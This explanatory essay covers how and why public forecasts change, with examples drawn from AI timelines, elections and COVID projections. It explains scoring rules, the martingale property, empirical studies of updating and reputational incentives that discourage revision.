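# Changing a public forecast: when revision is penalised, and how communities should respond

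## What counts as changing a forecast

A forecast revision is a change in the probability, date or distribution that a forecaster publicly gives for the same question. Weather services, election modellers and epidemiologists routinely revise their forecasts, as do people who publish AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. Audiences disagree about how to interpret these revisions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo put his even-odds date at around 2030. In *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "virtuous" updating and thought it absurd to demand a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the critic Gary Marcus took the same change as confirmation that US policy rested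 on "an idea that was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI".

People disagree about what a revision shows about the forecast it replaces, and about when the forecaster should lose standing for it. Much of this disagreement comes from grouping together changes that have little in common. This section introduces terms for telling them apart.

### What a forecast states

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave each candidate a 50% chance, and some people took this as a refusal to forecast. The blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) replies that a bookmaker who offers even odds on two equally strong-looking teams has not given up either. Another forecast at the time had the popular vote at 49 to 48 in favour of Kamala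 Harris. Those figures are shares of the vote rather than chances of winning, so neither forecast corrects the other.

A forecaster predicting when something will happen can spread probability over the possible dates. Newspapers usually print only one date from this distribution, often the mode (the most likely date) or the median (the date with half the probability on each side). When the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as forecasts of new technology often do, the median is usually later than the mode.

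A conditional forecast applies only if its stated condition is met. *Report 9 Impact of NPIs on COVID-19* (Ferguson, March 2020) presented an Imperial College London group's estimates of the epidemic's course. According to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), the group expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, with 81% of the population infected, if there were no control measures. That condition is as much a part of the forecast as the number of deaths.

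Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts. Of the 12 events given a 75% probability, 9 happened, which is exactly 75%. Of the 16 given 25%, only 3 happened (about 19%), and 2 of the 8 events called "impossible" also happened. The forecaster was therefore well calibrated at 75%, passably at 25% and badly at zero. But all three groups are small, and if one more of the 16 events had happened, the 25% group would have been perfectly calibrated.

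The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Kolassa's 64 forecasts average 0.199, a little better than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time.

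The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" to look good under whatever measure their employers used. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and halving it gives the version above. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

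The score also removes the incentive to hedge that worried Brier. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe.

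### Why one outcome settles little

None of this helps much in judging a single forecast. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, and a forecaster who gave it 70% has made no mistake when it fails. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 70%, another gives it 60%, and the day stays dry. The first gave a dry day a 30% chance and the second gave it 40%, so the outcome favours the second forecaster by only four to three. It would take something like ninety days of such forecasts to distinguish a gap of ten percentage points clearly from luck.

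A single result can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. One forecaster gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016, and later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice". If a rival had given her a 70% chance, Trump's victory would have been fifteen times as likely under the rival's forecast (30%) as under the first (2%). The result doesn't prove the 98% wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a reader who had trusted both forecasts equally beforehand would now have good reason to prefer the rival's.

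For most forecasts of public interest, it takes a long time to accumulate enough outcomes to judge them. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood make this point in the title of their 2024 paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Presidential elections are rare, and in a passage that opens the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), they argue that society does not have enough data to evaluate the forecasts empirically. AI timelines are even harder to evaluate, because each milestone happens at most once. Audiences probably read so much into revisions partly because of this delay, since a changed number looks like an admission of error years before any outcome is known.

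### Why forecasts change

Whether it is a confession depends on the cause.

New evidence is the most innocent reason to change a forecast. A forecaster who gives rain 30% at breakfast and 80% at noon, after seeing the radar, may have been right both times, given what was known at each point. But new evidence does not excuse every revision, because the earlier forecast also implied which evidence was likely to turn up. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their timelines sharply earlier (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), chiefly because a report led them to infer that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They changed their dates and also looked for what was wrong with the model, which seems the right reaction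 to a surprise of that size.

Correcting a mistake in data or code does show that the earlier forecast was defective. For example, an engineer might forecast the opening date of a bridge from a spreadsheet that counts public holidays as working days. That date is too early given the evidence the engineer already had, and the forecast is still a mistake even if the bridge, by luck, opens on that date. How much blame the engineer deserves depends on how easy the error was to catch and how many people relied on the forecast.

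Forecasters also change their models, meaning the methods they use to turn evidence into a number. They may come to think another model captures the question better, even if the old one contained no error. The new model may change the number little or not at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had forecast the automation of coding from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue, and their dates became only slightly earlier. Such agreement between methods mildly supports the old forecast. If a new method gives a very different answer, the earlier forecast depended heavily on the choice of method, and the forecaster should have been less sure of it.

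Sometimes the question changes. Anthropic, an AI company, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase precisely enough to test before putting the probability at around 6%. With a looser definition, the same writer, holding the same beliefs, would have given a higher figure. So when a forecaster redefines a question, readers can't tell whether the old forecast has changed until the forecaster also answers the original question. Forecasters can also redefine a question to hide a failed prediction, and those who drop the original wording without comment invite that suspicion.

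A conditional forecast lapses if its condition fails, and it can then never be tested. Every forecast of a contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump lapsed when Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, as did the Imperial estimate of 510,000 deaths once Britain locked down. A forecaster who added the condition afterwards would be evading the test, but the Imperial group stated theirs at the start.

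Revisions often have several causes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) They explained that they had new evidence from newly released AI models, had switched to a new version of the measure they relied on, and had cut their estimates of how long AI systems take to double the length of task they can manage, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also now thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks of about one year, not three. Because they published these reasons as well as the two dates, a reader can say that the first change was sound and the last too hasty.

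### Revisions that never happened

An apparent revision occurs when two published figures differ because they measure different things, not because the forecaster changed their mind. In a famous case, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee, nine days after the Imperial report, that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000 under the lockdown then in force. The Federalist wrote that he had "walked back" his predictions, and The Daily Wire that he had drastically downgraded them. Reason (2020) pointed out that neither claim was true, since the March report had already contained the lower figure for a lockdown. The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) reproduced a statement in which Ferguson said the estimate without controls still stood.

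Reason noted that Ferguson had changed one key estimate in a way that suggested a lower fatality rate than his group had assumed. Ferguson said that the virus looked slightly more transmissible and that the lethality estimates had not changed. The two accounts are not quite consistent, but on either one the real change was far smaller than the fall from half a million to 20,000 that the headlines wrongly reported.

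Dates are even easier to misread. In an invented example, a bridge's engineer publishes the forecast in the first row below, with the last 30% of the probability spread thinly over many later years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening, as first published | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| The same forecast if year 1 passes with no opening | – | 27% | 20% | 13% | 40% |

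The mode is year 1, since no other single year has as much as 25%. The median is year 3, because the running total is 25% after one year, 45% after two and 60% after three. Suppose a local paper asks the engineer for the most likely year and prints "year 1". A month later, another paper asks for the year by which the bridge will more likely than not be open and prints "year 3". Readers of both will conclude that the project has slipped by two years, although the engineer's probabilities have not changed. The first headline was also not a prediction that the bridge would open in year 1, since the engineer gave that only a 25% chance.

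Something similar happened with *AI 2027*. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new expectation that AI would code autonomously in the early 2030s. The article also quoted a post by Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines already extended past 2027 at publication and had since become "a bit longer still". The forecast had therefore moved later, but part of the gap between the headline dates already existed at publication.

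The second row of the table shows a different kind of change. If the bridge is still shut when year 1 ends, the engineer removes the 25% for that year and scales up the rest in proportion, so year 2 goes from 20% to 20/75, or about 27%. The median moves from year 3 to year 4. This is a true revision, based on the evidence that the bridge did not open, but the engineer's probabilities for the remaining years stay the same relative to each other.

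### Forecasts, policies and values

"Flip-flopping" is a charge from politics that applies to changes in policies or values rather than forecasts. A minister who promises a bridge without tolls and then introduces them has changed a policy, and the complaint is that people relied on the promise or that the minister never meant it. A resident who used to care most about a quick commute and now cares most about the river has changed a value. A forecaster hasn't promised to keep a probability fixed. Such a promise would mean ignoring new evidence, so that kind of consistency doesn't make a forecast better.

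Forecasts do influence policies. A ferry company that hears the bridge will open later may keep its boats for another year, even though its goals haven't changed. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their November 2026 forecast that if AI is about to automate AI research, companies should pause or slow its development. Someone could accept their dates but reject the pause, or favour a pause while expecting much later dates. Marcus conflated the forecast with the policy when he treated Kokotajlo's change as an indictment of national policy. If officials mistook a scenario for a firm date, they, the writers who chose the title, or both may be at fault, but that doesn't affect whether Kokotajlo was right to move his median once progress had slowed.

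The political charge also applies to forecasters in one case, when they change a number to suit their audience rather than to reflect the evidence. Mowshowitz vouched from personal dealings that the *AI 2027* team reported what they believed and were not chasing attention. Outsiders cannot check that, so they have to judge by whether the forecaster gave a reason for the change and whether that reason supports moving the number in that direction.

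## How much a good forecast should move

Probability theory limits how a good forecast can move, but the limits apply to averages. Critics often object to a revision because it is large or because it is the forecaster's third in a row in the same direction, yet even a long run of revisions in one direction can stay well within the limits.

### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Suppose the bridge engineer gives a 30% chance that the bridge will open this year. A safety inspection is due in June, and the engineer thinks the bridge has a 40% chance of passing. The chance of opening this year will rise to 60% if it passes and fall to 10% if it fails. The chance that it passes and opens this year is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the chance that it fails but still opens this year is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. These add up to 0.30, the engineer's current forecast.

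The same sum works for any event A and any set of possible findings e₁, e₂ and so on, as long as exactly one of them will turn up:

P(A) = P(e₁) × P(A given e₁) + P(e₂) × P(A given e₂) + …

A forecaster who handles evidence correctly will announce P(A given e₁) after finding e₁. By the law of total probability, today's forecast must equal the average of all the forecasts this person might later announce, weighted by how likely each one is. This is called the martingale property.

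An engineer who expects to revise a forecast upwards on average has set it too low. Suppose the engineer announces 30% but thinks the bridge has a 60% chance of passing. If the forecast will move to 60% after a pass and 10% after a failure, the later forecasts average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. The engineer's own beliefs therefore imply 40% today, and there is no reason to delay the revision. Waiting also makes the forecast less accurate, because the ten-point gap adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

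### How much movement to expect in total

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to work out how much a forecast should move in total. They add up the squares of all the changes in probability, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. If the first forecast is p, the expected total is p(1 − p), regardless of the kind of evidence or how often the forecaster updates.

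Because tomorrow's forecast averages to today's, the expected square of tomorrow's forecast exceeds the square of today's by the expected squared change. Summing these differences over every step cancels the middle terms and leaves the expected square of the last forecast minus the square of the first, p². The last forecast is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is p. The expected squared changes therefore add up to p − p², or p(1 − p).

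For the engineer's 30%, that gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecast can take four paths:

| Path of the forecast | Chance | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% → opens | 24% | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| 30% → 60% → doesn't open | 16% | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |
| 30% → 10% → opens | 6% | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 30% → 10% → doesn't open | 54% | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |

Weighting each total by its chance gives 0.060 + 0.072 + 0.051 + 0.027 = 0.21. With no inspection, the forecast would go straight from 30% to 100% or 0%, and the expected total would be 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, which is also 0.21.

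The table also shows why a single path is a weak test. The engineer updates perfectly in all four rows, yet the totals range from 0.05 to 0.85. A forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a correct updater starting there will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they think the true threshold is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who swings between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 per swing, and would need more than thirty swings to reach 1.31.

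Too little movement is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he starts at 50% and makes no gaffe, his chances rise a little every day. A hundred steps of half a percentage point take him from 50% to 100%, but the squared changes add up to 0.0025, a hundredth of the average. The observer has done nothing wrong, because there was initially a 50% chance that a gaffe would send the forecast to zero.

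Over many questions, the luck averages out and the test becomes useful. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting tournament. The volunteers' forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, and the same people tended to move too much in both halves of a year. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or 1% once the researchers removed very small trades. Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved more than five times as much as the formula allows.

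Excess movement can come from a bad first forecast as well as from overreaction to news. A forecaster who starts out badly overconfident and then corrects sensibly will still move too much.

### When steady drift is rational

The martingale property requires only that the average of the later forecasts match today's. A forecast can be very likely to fall slightly, provided there is a small chance that it will rise a lot. Some people mistakenly conclude that a good forecast should also be as likely to go up next as down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, once complained of watching others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions" and contrasted them with people whose beliefs follow a random walk. Lewis (2023) quotes the remark in *Rational predictions often update predictably* and argues that it rests on this mistake.

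When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, the forecast should usually fall as time passes without the event. Suppose a head of state has a 10% chance of dying within the year, at a constant rate. The chance of surviving the year is 0.9, so the chance of surviving either half is √0.9, or about 0.949. If the head of state is still alive after six months, the forecast for the rest of the year should therefore be about 5.1%. In January, the forecaster could have predicted this fall with 95% confidence. But a forecast of 5.1% in January would have been wrong, because there was also a 5.1% chance that the head of state would die by July and the forecast would rise to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible July forecasts average exactly 10%.

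Lewis thinks the pattern goes well beyond deadlines. His example is a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning re-election in 2022. Since the forecaster thinks Macron will probably win, they should also think the next piece of news will probably favour him. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the martingale property holds only if good news is twice as likely as bad. Forecasts above or below 50% therefore tend to move further from it in small steps, with occasional larger jumps back.

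This also explains why other people's updates can look predictable. A forecaster's expected upward and downward moves have to balance under the forecaster's own probabilities, but an onlooker may have different ones. Someone who was 90% sure Macron would win would have expected the 60% forecaster to drift upwards even faster. That expectation reflects their disagreement and doesn't show that the 60% forecaster was updating badly.

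It also doesn't show that the onlooker was the better forecaster. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90% each, and one person who puts them all at 99%. Nine of the ten happen. On those nine questions, the crowd moves towards the 99% forecaster, who can claim to have been ahead of it. Yet this person has the worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, because the one miss raises their score by more than the nine small gains lower it.

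Sluggish updating, or moving a stated forecast less than the evidence warrants, is still a fault. Forecasters may do it to protect their reputation as well as from bias. Steady drift in a forecast is slight evidence of sluggish updating, since sluggish forecasters drift too. Lewis suggests that a better test is to check calibration separately for first forecasts and later ones. If the first forecasts are well calibrated but the later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. The test needs a track record on many questions, which few public commentators have.

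### Why dates behave differently

A median date, such as those in AI timelines, doesn't obey the martingale property. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, about 6.7%, which puts the median ten years off. If five years pass without the event, the yearly chance is still about 6.7%, so the median is again ten years off. It has moved from year 10 to year 15, even though the forecaster's view of how likely the event is in any given year hasn't changed.

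The forecaster could have predicted this. There was a 71% chance of five quiet years, after which the median would be year 15. In the other 29% of cases, the event happens after about 2.4 years on average. Weighting these two dates by their probabilities gives an average of about year 11.3, compared with today's median of year 10. So the forecaster expects the median to move later, on average, but still shouldn't move it today, because year 10 is the median on today's evidence.

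In this example, the mean date starts at about year 14.4, and the later means average out to the same figure, as they should. But forecasters seldom publish a mean, partly because even a small chance that the event never happens makes it infinite. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a reader can't judge a path of means too erratic to be rational without knowing how widely the forecaster's probability was spread. A ten-year move in the mean would be large for someone who had been confident of the date to within a year or two, but small for someone whose distribution covered two centuries.

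Readers who want to check for bias should therefore look at the probability that the event happens by a fixed date. The chance that it happens by year 10 falls from 50% to 29% over the five quiet years. This fall is exactly offset by the 29% chance that the event would have happened in those years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. A forecaster whose median is still year 10 after five quiet years may seem not to have revised their forecast, but they have roughly doubled the yearly chance, from 6.7% to about 13%.

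The simplest case is a constant yearly chance of reaching a milestone. Someone who thinks AI systems are improving steadily towards the milestone will instead expect the yearly chance to rise, so a year in which it isn't reached pushes their median forecast back by less than a year.

### Carlsmith's argument about worry

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the martingale property to fears that AI will destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if the model was better than they had expected, but people who fully expected AI to improve that fast already had the relevant information. He thinks they knew it in the abstract and took it seriously only when they saw the model up close, as soldiers may know that war is terrible and still be shocked by the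 trenches. He advises people to worry now as much as they expect, on average, to worry later.

His main example concerns GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their forecast today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. But from a distance the danger feels remote, and they guess that even a scary GPT-6 would take them only to 20%, so they announce 18%. Such a person can lose money predictably. They would agree to sell for $30, if GPT-6 proves scary, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expect to value it at $20. When the time comes they will value it at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the awkward question of who would collect.)

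He had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that once such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

Carlsmith also uses a general limit on large increases. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. If someone at 1% thought they had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2% to their average future forecast, which is already more than 1%. So a person at 1% should give at most even odds to reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to reaching 10%. The limit also applies to pessimists who give survival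 a tiny probability.

Lewis's point rules out a crude version of this argument, on which anyone who expects to become more worried is irrational. Carlsmith had already rejected that version. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of moving up to 50% and a 20% chance of moving down to 10%. The probability-weighted average is 42%, so a forecaster who says 42% is correct and shouldn't raise the forecast now.

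Carlsmith also describes a case, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, that limits Lewis's rule of thumb. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' chance of dying is 8%. They should expect it to rise to 10% when no sign appears, even though they will probably survive. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely and catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, and can reasonably expect to grow more worried for some years. The size of the change can still reveal a mistake. A passenger who jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears either learned something else or had the wrong number to begin with.

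Deciding whether to trust one's later self is harder. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on board, but has no reason to raise it beforehand. A sceptic about AI risk could say the same about their fright at a new model. Carlsmith admits that this is a judgement call, but he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. That seems right for a forecaster who expects to learn new facts, but it is much less clear for one who expects only to feel differently about facts they already know. The mathematics doesn't settle whether to trust the later self, because the martingale property applies only to people who expect their later judgement to be sound.

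Consistency with an earlier forecast is a poor guide to how far to move once the evidence is in. Someone who forecasts 1% should see at most a 5% chance of later reaching 20%. If they now think 20%, Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and go to 20%, since the old estimate may simply have been far too low. Stopping at 3% to make the two forecasts look consistent would only produce a second bad forecast.

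### Do people who revise more forecast better?

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how updating habits relate to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's records, which contain over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and updated on at least ten questions. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the split fifty times. Using separate halves guards against a trivial result in which lucky questions produce both good scores and forecasts that appear to move little.

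The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. One who made 2.8 forecasts per question, rather than the typical 1.7, would score 0.33. One whose typical update was 10 percentage points, rather than the average 20, would also score 0.33. People who often re-entered their old number did slightly worse than those who didn't.

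People who made small updates were already more accurate on their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but were clearly more accurate by their last forecast. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

These results don't mean that forecasters should shrink their updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each update up to 30% smaller, the accuracy of the last forecasts fell by up to 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved it by about 0.3%. So these forecasters reacted slightly too little to news, even though Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in data from the same tournament. The most likely explanation is that many first forecasts were overconfident, and correcting them produced a lot of movement even though some people didn't correct them far enough. When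 Atanasov and colleagues ran the movement test themselves, people who made small updates came close to the benchmark, and most of the excess movement came from those who made large ones.

*Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) reports on a later challenge on a public site run by Good Judgment Inc, with 2,274 forecasters and 25 questions. People who forecast a question once had an average score of 0.46, and those who updated once averaged 0.33 (lower is better). This comparison favours updaters, because the site kept scoring old forecasts until the forecaster changed them, and updaters had later news to draw on. When Karvetski compared first forecasts with updates made on the same question on the same day, the updates still scored better, at 0.278 against 0.362.

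In a study of football predictions, however, revised forecasts were less accurate than the originals. *Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2018) followed 150 players of an online game who predicted the exact score of all 380 English Premier League matches in a season. The players revised only 6.3% of their 57,000 predictions. The revised scores were right 7.7% of the time, while the original picks for those matches would have been right 9.2% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences in player skill and match difficulty.

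The football result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The difference in exact scores comes to about 54 correct scores out of 3,582 revised predictions. Revised predictions were slightly better than the originals at picking whether the home side would win, lose or draw (36.6% correct against 35.2%), and the two were almost identical on the game's measure of closeness to the true score. Players also named a single score without giving probabilities, so a player who became a little less sure of 2–1 could only keep it or change it.

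### Cause or marker

None of these studies randomly assigned people to revise their forecasts, so frequent updaters could be more accurate because they update or because of the sort of people they are. The Good Judgment Project did randomly assign training, and about an hour of it improved accuracy by 8–10% and made updates 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the benefit to smaller updates and 17% to more frequent ones, though the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero. But the training also taught people to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. That should improve their first forecasts, which would then need smaller corrections, so the smaller updates may be a result of the improvement rather than a cause of it.

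Karvetski tried to rule out differences between people. Among 1,020 newcomers to the site, updates beat first forecasts made the same day by an even wider margin, scoring 0.220 against 0.367. This removes much of the effect of experience, but newcomers who return to a question may still be more diligent than those who don't. A stronger comparison uses 1,921 cases in which one person revised their own forecast within thirty days. The second forecast was better on average, and the gain was largest when both came on the same day, which left little time for news. From the comments people left, Karvetski concluded that some had misread the question or entered the wrong number, some had changed their minds after reading other forecasters' reasoning, and some had done more research. In those cases, returning to the question probably caused the improvement. But people choose to revise the forecasts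 they have come to doubt, and nobody knows how much a second look would improve the rest, if at all.

The players predicting football scores also revised without waiting for news, typically within about a minute of their first pick, and their exact-score predictions got worse. They couldn't see others' predictions without first giving up the right to revise, and a minute leaves little time for research. The difference fits a broader finding in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021). In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A passing doubt about a 2–1 scoreline is very weak evidence, so a player who revises because of it has probably overreacted.

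Singleton and colleagues propose telling some players, before they forecast, that sticking with their first judgement is likely to improve their results. Giving this advice to a random half of players, and asking a random half of probability forecasters to review their earlier forecasts, would show how much of the benefit comes from revising. For now, frequent small updates are good evidence that a forecaster is paying attention, but weak evidence that copying the pattern would make someone else more accurate.

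## Why concern for reputation discourages revision

Most people who publish forecasts care what their audience thinks of them, because a reputation for skill brings readers, clients and jobs. When they change a number, they risk a reputational penalty, meaning a loss of perceived competence, trust or standing. Even an audience that reasons perfectly about probability may think less of someone for revising. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to report a smaller change than they believe is warranted, or none.

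### How a fair audience marks a reviser down

Suppose a newspaper asks 200 forecasters whether a bridge will open this year, and yes and no are initially equally likely. Half the forecasters are skilled and half are unskilled, but readers can't tell which are which. Each forecaster receives two pieces of evidence, which economists call signals, a month apart. Each signal points to yes or no, and is right 80% of the time for a skilled forecaster and 60% of the time for an unskilled one. After each signal, the forecasters report the answer it supports.

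A forecaster revises when exactly one of the two signals is wrong. This happens to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of skilled forecasters and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of unskilled ones. Of the 80 forecasters who revise, 32 are skilled, so readers who see a revision should lower their estimate of the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 50% to 40%, before anyone knows whether the bridge will open. If a forecaster gives the same answer twice, the estimate should rise to 68 in 120, or 57%.

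Nobody here has reasoned badly. Revisions count against forecasters only because the unskilled have to make them more often.

After the year ends, readers can also check the reports against what happened:

| Reports | Share of skilled | Share of unskilled | Chance that the forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Wrong, then right | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Right, then wrong | 16% | 24% | 40% |
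| Wrong twice | 4% | 16% | 20% |

If a forecaster's first signal pointed to yes and a second, equally reliable signal points to no, the bridge is as likely to open as not. Revising guarantees one right report and one wrong one, and so a reputation of 40%. Repeating yes gives an even chance of a reputation of 64% or 20%, which averages 42%. A forecaster who cares only about reputation will therefore repeat the first answer and keep quiet about the second signal.

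Two percentage points is a small incentive to stand firm, but the incentive grows if the rewards go mainly to the forecasters with the best reputations. If a broadcaster hires only forecasters who seem more likely than not to be skilled, those who stand firm get the job half the time and those who revise never do.

The temptation to stand firm also grows as more forecasters give in to it, even if readers realise what they are doing. If everyone with conflicting signals stands firm, readers will learn to ignore the second report and judge people by the first. They will then put the chance that a forecaster is skilled at 57% if the first report was right and 33% if it was wrong. A forecaster with conflicting signals who stands firm can therefore expect a rating of 45% on average. If readers still gave the rare reviser 40%, revising would lower the forecaster's expected rating by five points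 instead of two.

Readers lose information when forecasters refuse to revise. If forecasters report honestly, two matching reports are right 83% of the time, and a change of answer means that both answers are equally likely to be right. If everyone stands firm, every final report is right 70% of the time, and readers can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The second signal is no better than the first, so new evidence deserves no more weight than old. Readers see only the answers, not the evidence behind them. Forecasters benefit from accuracy only through their reputation.

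### When a revision is a sign of skill

The result reverses if skilled forecasters learn faster than unskilled ones. Suppose that forecasters know whether they are skilled, and that a skilled forecaster's first signal is right 60% of the time and the second 90%, while each of an unskilled forecaster's signals is right 60% of the time.

| Reports | Share of skilled | Share of unskilled | Chance that the forecaster is skilled |
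|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 54% | 36% | 60% |
| Wrong, then right | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Right, then wrong | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong twice | 4% | 16% | 20% |

Everyone's first signal is now equally poor, so only the last report affects a forecaster's reputation. A skilled forecaster with conflicting signals knows that the second is right six times in seven. Revising gives an expected reputation of 6/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 20%, or about 54%, while keeping the first forecast gives about 26%. Unskilled forecasters with conflicting signals can expect 40% either way, so they have no reason to hide the second signal.

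Even in this favourable case, revising slightly harms a forecaster's reputation until the outcome is known. Among skilled forecasters, 42% revise, compared with 48% of unskilled ones, so the chance that a forecaster who revises is skilled falls from 50% to 47%. Skilled forecasters accept that loss because they expect the outcome to make up for it. If the question will take decades to settle, they may not live to see that happen.

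*Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) works out when each pattern should appear. In its model, a consultant reports twice on whether a project will be profitable, and the company's owner then decides whether to invest. Consultants know their own ability, and their next contract pays more the more able they seem. Every consultant's second signal is better than their first, and a mediocre consultant's first signal is worthless. Which pattern appears depends on whether able or mediocre consultants have more reason to trust the second signal when the two signals disagree.

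Skilled consultants who change their minds always report it honestly. Mediocre consultants do too, as long as the skilled consultants' early signals are fairly poor. But the better those early signals are, the more a correct first report suggests ability, and beyond some point mediocre consultants start defending first reports they no longer believe.

One of Li's examples shows how much damage this can do. Only one consultant in a thousand is skilled, with a first signal that is right 95% of the time and a second that is always right. The other 999 get a first signal that is no better than a coin toss and a second that is right 90% of the time. When the two conflict, they stick with the first half the time. Their final reports would be right 90% of the time if they were honest, but this habit lowers that to 70%. Compared with the 50% accuracy of the first signal alone, the owner loses half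 of the improvement the second signal could have brought, because unskilled consultants want to pass for skilled ones.

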